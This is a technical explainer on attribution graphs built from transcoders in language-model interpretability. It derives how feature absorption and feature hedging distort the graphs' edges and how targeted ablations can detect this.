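# How Feature Absorption and Feature Hedging Distort the Edges of Traced Circuits

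## How a circuit is traced and what an edge means

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model produces a particular output on a particular prompt. Researchers train a second, simpler network to imitate parts of the model, using units that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They then compute an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words), the active units and the candidate outputs, and each edge is a number for how strongly one node influences another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known form of the method. Its graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has one path from units for Michael Jordan to units for basketball, and another from the words "plays" and "sport" to units that promote the names of sports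 in general.

The units in the graph come from a learned dictionary. Two known faults of such dictionaries, feature absorption and feature hedging, change when a unit responds or what it contributes when it does. Every edge is a product of those quantities, so either fault can distort the graph's edges.

### Why transcoders replace the MLP layers

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately through a large set of neurons with a nonlinear step in the middle.

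A true feature is a concept that the model itself represents or computes. One neuron typically responds to many unrelated true features, probably because the model has to store more features than it has neurons and therefore uses overlapping directions for them.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was an early answer. It takes a vector of activations a, turns it into a long list of numbers f that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list:

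f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent. (The term in the circuit-tracing papers is "feature", which is easy to confuse with the true features.) The function σ sets low values to zero. The encoder weights W_enc determine when a latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder weights W_dec contain the direction it writes. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the average number active at once is its L0.

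An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turned one set of concepts into another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains the difficulty with the example of a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP and another latent after it. The first latent affects the second through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. An experiment on one prompt may show that the Polish-surname latent mattered there, but not whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the later latent would still fire on another prompt with a Polish surname.

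A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP as a whole. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the true MLP output and the predicted one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations and so discourages having many latents on at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Dunefsky and colleagues checked that the change of target did not make the latents harder to interpret. They rated 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents.

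What has just been described is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), whose latents write only to the output of their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues preferred a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT latent also reads from one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for its own MLP output and for that of every later layer. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ therefore sums contributions from all latents at that layer or below:

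ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

where a(ℓ′) holds the activations of the latents at layer ℓ′. All layers train together. The reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over layers, and the sparsity penalty is λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i), summed over all latents, where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of latent i's decoder vectors laid end to end and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a latent that is already strongly active costs little extra for growing stronger, and the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active latents.

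The extra decoders let a single CLT latent do a job that a PLT must repeat across layers. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so a piece of information stays readable only if successive layers keep amplifying it. A PLT needs a separate latent for this in each of those layers, and all of them appear in the graph. However, a CLT's decoder is larger by a factor of about half the number of layers, so much open work still uses PLTs. For example, the Qwen-3 transcoders in the open-source library circuit-tracer are PLTs.

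### The local replacement model

The simplest way to use a set of trained transcoders is to replace every MLP with them. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on an 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. That is a respectable result, but errors in early layers feed into later ones, and an explanation of the substitute may not explain the original model.

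Analysts therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how to build it step by step.

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and replace each MLP with its transcoder.
2. At every layer and token, add an error term: the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. This is a constant vector, valid for that prompt alone.
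3. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the denominators of the normalisation steps at the values they took in the original run.

On this one prompt, the result has exactly the same internal activations and outputs as the original model. This match is guaranteed because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders missed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

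Freezing the attention weights and normalisation makes a latent's pre-activation, the value it computes before its activation function, a linear function of the activations of earlier latents. The input to any MLP is the residual stream, which in the local replacement model is a sum of token embeddings (the vectors that initially represent the tokens), error vectors, and decoder vectors multiplied by their latents' activations. Each term reaches its destination either unchanged or through attention heads. A frozen head multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight, frozen normalisation divides by a fixed number, and the receiving latent's encoder takes a dot product. These operations are all linear, so the only nonlinearity left is the activation function, which is ReLU or, in the CLT, a JumpReLU that outputs zero below a threshold and the unchanged value above it.

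### What an edge measures

Linearity gives the edges an exact definition. For a source latent s and a target latent t,

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of the source's activation raises the target's pre-activation. Written out for a CLT, the virtual weight is

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from the source's up to the one before the target's

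where d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J(ℓ) is the fixed matrix that carries a vector from the source's token at layer ℓ to the target's token and layer. J(ℓ) adds up every linear route between the two places, whether straight along the residual stream or through one or more frozen attention heads. For a PLT the sum has a single term. On the straight route it reduces to a dot product of the source's decoder with the target's encoder, which is the form in which Dunefsky and colleagues first gave it (leaving normalisation aside). That part depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every prompt, while the part through attention heads changes with the attention patterns.

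Edges from tokens and error terms follow the same rule, except that the whole embedding or error vector replaces a_s times the decoder vector. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because an error term is a recorded constant whose value nothing in the graph explains.

If one adds up all the edges that arrive at a target, the total is the target's pre-activation h_t, apart from any constant that the bias terms contribute:

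h_t = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

*Circuit Tracing* states this for language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same accounting. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, breaking a target's pre-activation down into earlier latents, errors and inputs.

In this example with invented numbers, the residual stream has only two dimensions, and two latents are active on the same token. One, labelled "Michael Jordan", has activation 4 and decoder (0.6, 0.8). The other, labelled "sport", has activation 2 and decoder (1, 0). A later latent, labelled "say basketball", has encoder (0.5, 0.5) and a threshold of 1.5.

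| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge to "say basketball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 4 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 2.8 |
| "sport" | 2 | 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | | | 3.8 |

Calculating the pre-activation from the residual stream gives the same answer as adding the edges. The two latents together write (4.4, 3.2) to the stream, and the dot product of that vector with the encoder is 3.8. This is above the threshold, so "say basketball" fires. If the Michael Jordan latent were switched off, the pre-activation would be 1.0 and "say basketball" would not fire, although the edge from "sport" would be unchanged. If the Michael Jordan latent were instead on an earlier token and one head copied its output across with an attention weight of 0.5, its virtual weight would fall to 0.35 and its edge to 1.4.

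An edge represents a direct effect. An effect that passes through other latents appears as a path of several edges. The graph does not show effects on attention patterns, because those patterns are frozen.

An edge is exact only for the local replacement model, and the original model may compute its output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two models' steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it by changing the activation of some latents and measuring how the others respond. They point out that such a test is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge already describes a linear effect of the source's decoder on the target's encoder. The test is more informative about effects further along the path. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each latent in turn and measured the change in the latents downstream. These changes had a rank correlation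 of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

### Silent latents and pruning

Under this formula, every edge leaving s is zero when a_s is zero, however large its virtual weights, which matters a good deal for absorption. Standard graphs accordingly include only active latents, roughly a hundred per token out of up to tens of millions in the dictionary, so a suppressed latent gets no node. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts with known and unknown names to find the latents for declining to answer, which are inactive when the model recognises a name. Similarly, when a dictionary keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, the standard graph holds the original selection fixed and so misses latents that an intervention would push across the cutoff, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) points out.

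Even with only the active latents, a short prompt can yield millions of edges, too many to read. The pruning procedure divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target, so each target's input shares add up to one. In the example above, the shares are 74% and 26%. To calculate a node's influence on the output, the procedure multiplies the shares along each path from the node to an output node, weights the result by that output's probability, and sums over all paths. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a set fraction of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and prunes the edges in the same way.

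Ameisen and colleagues kept about 80% of the influence for nodes and 98% for edges, thresholds they describe as arbitrary and chosen by hand. Version 0.5.0 of the *circuit-tracer* library, which Decode Research's *Releases* page lists under 18 April, uses the same thresholds by default. According to its package page, the library also caps graphs at 7,500 latents and ten output tokens, or fewer tokens if they already cover 95% of the probability. Users can change all these settings. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper that introduced the library, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use 0.95 for edges in their worked example, so two published graphs may have been filtered differently.

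At the original settings, pruning removes roughly nine nodes in ten and leaves about one edge in 500. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and analysts then group latents with similar roles into supernodes by hand. For example, on a prompt that asks for the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three push the output towards the letter D, so the analysts group them into one supernode.

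### Absorption, hedging and three kinds of wrong edge

Absorption requires a hierarchy of true features, in which a parent feature is present whenever its child is, as "city in the United States" is present whenever "Detroit" is. An ideal dictionary would fire two latents on the word Detroit, one for each feature. But the sparsity penalty is lower if only one fires, and the reconstruction is just as good if the Detroit latent writes the "US city" direction along with its own while the general latent stays off. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect and traced it to the pressure for sparsity. To a person reading through examples, the general latent looks like a clean detector of American cities, but it doesn't fire on Detroit, and perhaps not on New York.

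Hedging requires only correlated features and too few latents to represent them all. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for snow but none for skiing. Texts about skiing often mention snow, so when the snow latent fires, skiing is sometimes present but missing from the reconstruction. Adding a little of the skiing direction to the snow latent lowers the squared error on average, though it introduces a small error on every text about snowploughs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the reconstruction loss causes this mixing. If two concepts are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative amount of the other. Hedging gets worse as a dictionary gets narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets wider.

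Both papers studied SAEs. Transcoders are trained under the same two pressures, so there is good reason to expect the same faults in them, but the size of those faults would have to be measured.

Under feature absorption or feature hedging, the incoming edges in an attribution graph still sum to the pre-activation, because the error terms make up any difference. This would be true even with a very bad dictionary. But the graph attributes some influences to the wrong latent, which can happen in three ways.

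An edge is missing when a true feature has a real influence but the graph has no edge from that feature's latent to represent it. For example, a prompt about Detroit might lead the model to name an American state, partly because Detroit is an American city. If absorption has kept the "US city" latent from activating on this prompt, that latent has no node in the graph and therefore no edge to the answer.

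An edge is duplicated when one real influence shows up as several edges from different latents. This can happen within a single graph, as when a prompt mentions both Detroit and New York. Across prompts, the same step can start from a Detroit latent in one graph, a New York latent in another and the general latent in a third. Someone comparing these graphs may mistake one mechanism for three.

A misattributed edge starts at a latent whose label does not name the true cause. The Detroit latent's edge to the answer is partly misattributed, since some of its strength comes from "US city". Hedging also produces misattributed edges. When the snow latent fires on a text about a snowplough, the skiing direction mixed into its decoder can give it an edge to a latent for ski resorts, and a reader of the graph would attribute that edge to snow.

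## What absorption does to edges, derived from the edge formula

This section combines the published edge formula, A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), with a published description of how absorption changes a dictionary's weights to derive what the attribution graph would look like. These results have not been measured. The section uses one example throughout, adapted from Chanin and colleagues. The parent feature is "starts with S", the child feature is the word "short", and a later latent, T, responds only to the information that a word starts with S. T might help the model answer a question about spelling.

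### Why sparsity favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss of a simple SAE. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", two perpendicular vectors of length one. Leaving other features aside, the activation vector is p on most words that start with S and p + c on "short". The proof considers a family of dictionaries in which a number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

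| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | p − δc | p |
| Child | c | c + δp |

On an ordinary S word the parent latent has activation 1, the child latent is silent, and the output is p. On "short", the parent's activation is (p − δc) · (p + c) = 1 − δ and the child's is 1. The output is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is correct for every δ. The sparsity penalty, however, does depend on δ. With the penalty λ‖z‖₁, the two latents cost 2λ on "short" without absorption and (2 − δ)λ with it. If "short" makes up a fraction q of the inputs, the average loss falls by λqδ. Training within this family therefore pushes δ up to 1, where one active latent replaces two at no cost in reconstruction.

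The proof shows that the loss falls as absorption increases within one family of dictionaries, but not that absorption is the best of all possible solutions. It also ignores the length of the child's decoder, which grows from 1 to √2 (about 1.41) as δ goes from 0 to 1. Length matters because SAE training often fixes decoder lengths at 1, and the CLT penalty multiplies each activation by the decoder's length. With length included, the penalty on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²) in units of λ, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Absorption still reduces the penalty, but by less than when length is ignored. Under the CLT's tanh penalty, the total goes from 2 tanh(κ) to tanh(1.41κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the scale of the activations. When κ is large enough that both tanh values are close to 1, absorption almost halves the penalty.

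The same construction works for a transcoder, although the proof doesn't cover it directly because a transcoder reads from one place and writes to another. Suppose an MLP turns p and c into output directions p′ and c′ respectively, which are again perpendicular unit vectors. If the parent latent has encoder p − δc and decoder p′, and the child latent has encoder c and decoder c′ + δp′, then the transcoder writes p′ + c′ on "short" for every δ, and the penalty falls exactly as before.

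*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for both SAEs and transcoders. If some encoder can give each parent feature one latent that fires on all of that parent's children, then some encoder can also produce an absorbed version, in which one child has its own latent and the parent's latent fires only on the remaining children. The paper also shows that a dictionary with more latents than true features can reach zero reconstruction loss in many ways, some of which recover no true feature. These results establish that absorption is possible and that good reconstruction does not rule it out, but the sparsity argument is needed to explain why training would lead to absorption.

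*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as the parent's latent failing to fire on some of the inputs that contain the child. This definition covers only activations, but edges also depend on what the latents write. *Broken Latents*, a study of toy SAEs, points out that absorption requires an asymmetry between encoder and decoder. In the example, the child latent at δ = 1 responds to c alone but writes both c′ and p′. Its incoming edges depend on its encoder and its outgoing edges on its decoder, so absorption affects them differently.

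### The outgoing edge moves to the child

Let T's encoder be p′, and suppose that nothing alters the layer's output on its way to T. The virtual weight from the parent latent to T is then p′ · p′ = 1, and the one from the child latent is (c′ + δp′) · p′ = δ. Multiplying by the activations on "short" gives the edges:

| Dictionary | Parent's activation | Parent → T | Child's activation | Child → T | T's total input |
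|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (δ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed (δ = 1) | 0 | no node | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole edge has moved from the parent to the child. The total is the same because T receives the dot product of its encoder with everything the layer writes, and absorption doesn't change that sum. No check based on totals can detect the move. For example, Ameisen and colleagues score graphs by how much of the influence comes from latents rather than error nodes. Both dictionaries in the table reconstruct perfectly, so both would get the highest possible score.

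Switching off the child latent would not expose the problem either. In the original model, this intervention subtracts c′ + p′ from the MLP's output, which removes the letter information and lowers T from 1 to 0, as the edge predicts. To find out which part of the decoder matters, one has to remove its p′ component and repeat the intervention, as Chanin and colleagues did with a "short" latent in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

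In the absorbed graph, the edge from "starts with S" to T is missing, and the edge from "short" to T is misattributed. A graph for the word "snake" might still have the edge from "starts with S" if no "snake" latent has absorbed the letter. The same computation would then look like a general rule in the "snake" graph and a fact about a single word in the absorbed graph.

### The incoming edge from the letter source disappears

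To see the incoming side, add two latents from an earlier layer, each with activation 1. L writes the letter direction p, and W writes the word direction c. Assume that the original MLP computes p′ from p alone, so that the letter information in its output really does come from L. The dot products of these vectors with the two encoders are as follows:

| Edge | Ideal dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
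|---|---|---|
| L → parent | 1 | no node |
| W → parent | 0 | no node |
| L → child | 0 | 0 |
| W → child | 1 | 1 |

The path to T is L → parent → T with the ideal dictionary and W → child → T with the absorbed one. The second path looks as though the model recognised a word and looked up its first letter. The influence scores used in pruning would attribute all of T's input to L in the first graph and to W in the second. If L affects the output only through T, its influence in the second graph is zero and pruning deletes it.

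Each latent's incoming edges still sum to its pre-activation. But the total of the edges into the pair falls from 2 in the ideal graph to 1 in the absorbed graph, because the edge from L is gone and no other edge replaces it.

Training does not correct this, because the reconstruction loss depends on what the latents write, and any encoder that fires at the right times satisfies it. Since "short" always starts with S, an encoder that detects the word indicates the letter as reliably as one that detects the letter itself. The error terms can't correct it either, because they adjust the layer's output and have no incoming edges. Absorption is thus one way a transcoder can lose mechanistic faithfulness, the general problem discussed in Olah's *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025).

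The absorbed graph has no path from L to T, which implies that removing L should leave T at 1. An experiment can check this. In the original model, removing L takes p out of the MLP's input, so the MLP stops writing p′ and T falls to 0. If the model had looked up the letter from the word, T would have stayed at 1. The experiment can therefore distinguish a true word lookup from an absorbed letter feature, which look the same in the graph.

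This works only if the MLP's output can change in response to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues usually test their graphs by "constrained patching", in which they calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers beforehand and hold them fixed, so no MLP in that range reacts to the change. The range would have to end before the layer with the absorbed pair. Repeating the experiment on a word like "snake", where the parent latent fires and the graph does predict a drop, would also help. A drop on "short" does not prove absorption on its own, since the transcoder might have failed to reconstruct some of the letter information, but in that case an error node should have a large edge to T.

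The same arithmetic applies when the target of an edge is absorbed. L is a valid source, but its edge to "starts with S" is missing because the target has no node, and the edge does not transfer to the child latent. Absorption therefore preserves the pair's total influence on later latents but reduces the influence of earlier latents on the pair.

With per-layer transcoders the loss may be partial, because several layers in a row often amplify the same information. Suppose a letter latent in layer 1 writes the letter direction with strength 1, a letter latent in layer 2 detects this and adds another 1, and T in layer 3 reads the sum of 2. With ideal dictionaries, all of T's input traces back to the layer-1 latent, half of it directly and half through layer 2. If layer 2 has absorbed the letter feature into "short", the half that passes through layer 2 traces back to the word instead, and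 the layer-1 letter latent keeps only half its influence. Ameisen and colleagues call it "chain-breaking" when one missing latent in an amplification chain stops an analyst from tracing any further, and they list a lower risk of it as one advantage of CLTs. A CLT can do without the layer-2 latent, but if absorption affects its layer-1 latents, the "short" latent's decoders for all later layers can contain the letter direction. The virtual weight sums over those decoders, so the entire edge moves to "short".

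### Removing the word can switch the parent back on

Removing W instead of L reveals a different error. The only path to T in the absorbed graph is W → child → T, so by this graph, T should fall from 1 to 0. But the parent's encoder is p − c, so its pre-activation rises from 1 − 1 = 0 to 1 when the word signal is removed. The parent latent then fires and writes p′, which keeps T at 1. T also stays at 1 in the original model, because the letter information there never depended on W.

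In the trained weights, L excites the parent latent and W inhibits it by the same amount, but the graph shows neither connection because an inactive latent has no node. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive latents that are only "one ablation away" from being active, and the parent is one of these.

The table below gives T for each combination of sources. In the last column, the transcoder recomputes all its activations after the intervention, so inactive latents can become active.

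| Sources left in place | Original model | Prediction from the absorbed graph | Absorbed transcoder, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recomputing the activations corrects the prediction for removing W but not the one for removing L. The error for L comes from the child latent's encoder, so a better way of drawing graphs from the same dictionary would not fix it.

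How easily the parent latent starts firing again depends on the activation function. With ReLU, the parent in this example fires as soon as the word signal weakens. With JumpReLU, its pre-activation must first cross a threshold, and in a dictionary that keeps only the k highest-scoring latents, it must displace one of them. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* calls the distance from the pre-activation to the point where the latent starts to fire the latent's margin, and finds that interventions in SAEs often push some latent across that point.

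A silent parent can also make two interventions on the child seem to contradict each other. Setting the child latent to zero subtracts p′ from the layer's output and lowers T to 0. The parent latent stays silent because its activation depends on the layer's input, which has not changed. Removing W also silences the child, yet T stays at 1. The model has only one mechanism, which the dictionary has divided between two latents, but an analyst might mistake this for a backup mechanism.

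### Partial absorption and several children

When δ is between 0 and 1, both latents fire on "short" and both have edges to T, 1 − δ from the parent and δ from the child. The parent latent now has a node, so its incoming edges also appear, +1 from L and −δ from W. The edge from W is negative because the parent latent fires less when the child latent already writes some of the letter direction. It doesn't mean that the word "short" partly suppresses the model's information that the word starts with S, though the graph could be read that way.

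The negative edge also distorts the influence scores, because pruning uses absolute values. At δ = 0.5, the parent and the child each supply half of T's input. L accounts for two thirds of the absolute input to the parent (1 out of 1.5) and none of the input to the child, so it gets a third of the influence on T. W gets the other two thirds, although it has no effect on T in the original model.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* identifies variation in the strength of the true features as one cause of partial absorption. The child latent writes the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, so when the actual ratio varies, the parent latent has to fire weakly to make up the difference. In sample activations from a toy SAE in Chanin and colleagues' appendix, the child latent's activation is 1.27 and the parent latent's is 0.22 when both true features have strength 1. For the reconstruction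 to be exact, the child's decoder must contain about 0.61 of the parent's direction, so the edges to a target like T would be 0.78 from the child and 0.22 from the parent. If the parent feature weakens to 0.90, the child's edge is still 0.78 and the parent's falls to 0.12. At 0.75, the parent latent does not fire. The child's edge carries most of the letter signal but hardly changes with the signal's strength, and the parent's edge represents only a correction.

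A single token can also have several child features of the same parent. "Short" is a particular word, a word that starts with "sh", and an adjective that starts with S, and each implies the parent. If four child latents are active together and share the letter direction equally, T gets four edges of 0.25 instead of the ideal graph's one edge of 1. Chanin and colleagues warn that their measure of absorption misses such cases because it requires a single latent with a much larger effect than the others.

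Small edges are also easier to lose in pruning. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* discards every edge below a fixed size. If that size were 0.3, pruning would keep the single edge and remove all four smaller ones. Pruning by cumulative influence can have the same effect. Suppose that letter information accounts for 20% of the total influence in a graph and that five unrelated nodes account for 16% each. Hanna and Ameisen keep the top nodes until they account for 80% of the influence. This would keep a single letter latent and four of the unrelated nodes. But if four children split the letter information equally, each has only 5%. The five unrelated nodes then reach 80% on their own, and all four children are pruned. Analysts usually form supernodes after pruning, so grouping can't recover these children.

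This dilution requires the children to be active on the same token. In a prompt with several different S words, an ideal parent latent would have a separate node on each word anyway, so absorption would not increase the number of edges. It would change their labels, so one step of the computation would appear as a set of unrelated word lookups.

### Small weights with large activations

So far the letter and word directions have had equal strength. Now suppose the MLP writes the word direction much more strongly, so that its output on "short" is p′ + 4.9c′. If decoders have length 1, a fully absorbed child latent has the decoder 0.2p′ + 0.98c′ and an activation of 5. Its virtual weight to T is 0.2, a fifth of the parent's, but its edge is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues found in the Gemma SAE has roughly these proportions.

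The difference matters because some analyses use the weights without the activations. Dunefsky and colleagues split transcoder circuits into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not, and the second part is attractive because it holds for every prompt. An analyst who ranked T's inputs by virtual weight would find the parent latent near the top and the child far below it. The child's weight would also be easy to dismiss as noise, because Ameisen and colleagues report that even latents that never fire together can have sizeable virtual weights between them, which they call interference. The attribution graph for a prompt with "short" shows the child's edge at full strength because it multiplies the weight by the activation.

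To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the source's average activation, using an average that counts cases more when the target is strongly active. They observe that many extremely small virtual weights get high scores, as expected for a latent with a small weight and a large activation. But the average also depends on how often the two latents fire together, so the score corrects for the small weight but not for the rarity of the word. If one S word in a hundred is "short", and T is equally active on all S words, the child's score is 0.01 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.01, while the parent's is 0.99.

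In this example, the weights are a better guide to the model's general rule, since the strong connection from "starts with S" to T is real, while the graph better shows which latent carried the information on one prompt. If a latent with a strong virtual weight to T is inactive on a prompt where its label clearly applies, and a more specific latent supplies T's input instead, an analyst has reason to suspect absorption and try removing the letter source.

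## What hedging does to edges, derived from the edge formula

Like the account of absorption, this one is derived rather than measured. It combines the edge formula with the least-squares solution for a dictionary that has too few latents. In the main example, an MLP writes direction f1 for snow and direction f2 for skiing, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. The dictionary has a latent for snow but none for skiing. A later latent T, labelled "ski resort", has encoder f2, so it reads only the skiing direction. The layer's output reaches T unchanged.

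### Why a blended latent has a lower squared error

Suppose the snow latent has activation 1 when snow is present and 0 otherwise, and that skiing appears in 20% of snow texts and never without snow. If the latent's decoder is f1 + βf2, the squared error is (1 − β)² on a snow text with skiing and β² on one without. The average over all snow texts is

0.2(1 − β)² + 0.8β²

The average squared error is 0.2 for a clean decoder (β = 0) and reaches its minimum of 0.16 at β = 0.2. The clean decoder makes one large error in every five texts. Blending makes that error a little smaller and introduces small errors in the other four texts, which add very little to the loss once squared. If the loss were the plain distance instead of its square, the average would be 0.2 + 0.6β and the clean decoder would be best.

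The same calculation covers other relationships between the two features. If the latent switches on and off with f1 and the dictionary has a decoder bias (a constant vector that it adds on every input), the least-squares solution is an ordinary regression. The bias contains f2 in proportion to how often f2 occurs when f1 is absent. The latent's decoder contains f2 in proportion to its rate when f1 is present minus its rate when f1 is absent.

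| Relation between f1 and f2 | f2 when f1 is present | f2 when f1 is absent | f2 in the decoder | f2 in the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | 0 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independence | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Chanin and colleagues used these probabilities when they trained one-latent SAEs for their paper on hedging. The regression applies equally to transcoders, which also minimise squared error.

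### Why more sparsity pressure does not cure it

In the hierarchical case, the snow latent fires on the same texts and with the same strength whatever β is, so the penalty on its activation doesn't change. Blending some skiing into the encoder too doesn't make the latent fire on more texts, as Chanin and colleagues point out, because skiing never occurs without snow. In the anti-correlated case, the encoder acquires a negative amount of f2, which can only make the latent fire less. A stronger penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated but f2 sometimes occurs alone. A latent with a blended encoder then fires on extra texts, and a high enough penalty can give the clean latent a lower loss.

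The CLT penalty discourages blending because it includes the decoder length, here √(1 + β²). But the slope of this length is zero at β = 0, while the reconstruction loss falls as soon as β increases from zero, so the penalty can shrink the blend but never remove it. If the penalty is λ times activation times length, with the activation held at 1, then setting λ = 1 reduces the best β only from 0.2 to 0.13.

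Allowing too few latents to fire can cause blending even in a dictionary with a latent for every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) for an SAE that has no biases, uses the same directions for encoder and decoder, and lets only the K most active latents fire. If some inputs contain more than K features, the clean dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error, because adding a little of an excluded feature to a latent that does fire lowers the error.

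In the worked example, K is 1, and f1 occurs alone 40% of the time and together with f2 another 40%. The clean dictionary has an average error of 0.4. A dictionary whose first latent mixes f1 and f2 in the ratio 3 to 2 has an error of 0.154. On an input with f1 alone, this latent writes 0.46 of the f2 direction, so a target that reads f2 gets an edge of 0.46 even though f2 is absent. Because f2 never occurs alone in this example, a dictionary in which one latent writes f1 and the other writes f1 + f2 has zero error, but this solution is absorption. A very low L0 can therefore lead to either hedging or absorption.

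### An edge on every snow text

With β = 0.2, the virtual weight from the snow latent to T is (f1 + 0.2f2) · f2 = 0.2. The error node supplies whatever is needed to make T's input correct.

| Text | Snow latent → T | Error node → T | T's total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow without skiing | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Snow and skiing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

An ideal dictionary would have no edge from snow to T, and an edge of 1 from a skiing latent when skiing is present.

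The false edge exists on every snow text, but a standard graph omits it when T's total input is zero, because T then doesn't fire and has no node. The edge appears if T also gets input from another source. For example, if an earlier layer supplies an input of 1, the graph has edges of 1, 0.2 and −0.2 into T, and the two that cancel make up 29% of the absolute input that pruning counts. The edge can also appear when the target is a candidate output, because candidate outputs have nodes regardless of their inputs from any one layer.

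On a skiing text, the larger problem is the error node. Suppose an earlier latent L1 supplies the snow information, another latent L2 the skiing information, and the MLP computes f2 from L2 alone. In an ideal graph, all of T's input from this layer traces back to L2. In the hedged graph, none of it does. Instead, 80% traces back to the error node and stops there, and the remaining 20% traces back to L1, which has no effect on T in the original model.

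Switching off the snow latent would seem to confirm the false edge. This intervention subtracts f1 + 0.2f2 from the MLP's output, so T falls by 0.2, the amount the edge predicts. Removing L1 is a better test because the graph predicts that T will fall from 1 to 0.8, but T stays at 1 in the original model. Removing L2 would show the opposite error, since T falls to 0 although the graph has no path from L2.

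A CLT latent can hedge separately in each of its decoders. If the MLPs in three layers each write the skiing direction with strength 1, the snow latent's decoders for those layers can each contain 0.2 of that direction. A target after those layers gets one edge of 0.6 from the snow latent and three error edges of 0.8. With per-layer transcoders, three snow latents would each have an edge of 0.2 to the target. The falsely attributed fraction is the same in both cases, but the single CLT edge is easier to mistake for a real connection.

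### What error nodes can reveal

Unlike absorption, hedging changes how much influence comes from error nodes, but graph scores can still mislead. With a clean snow decoder, the error node would supply all of T's input on a skiing text. Hedging lowers this to 80%, so a score that increases with influence from latents would rise, even though the extra 20% comes from the wrong latent.

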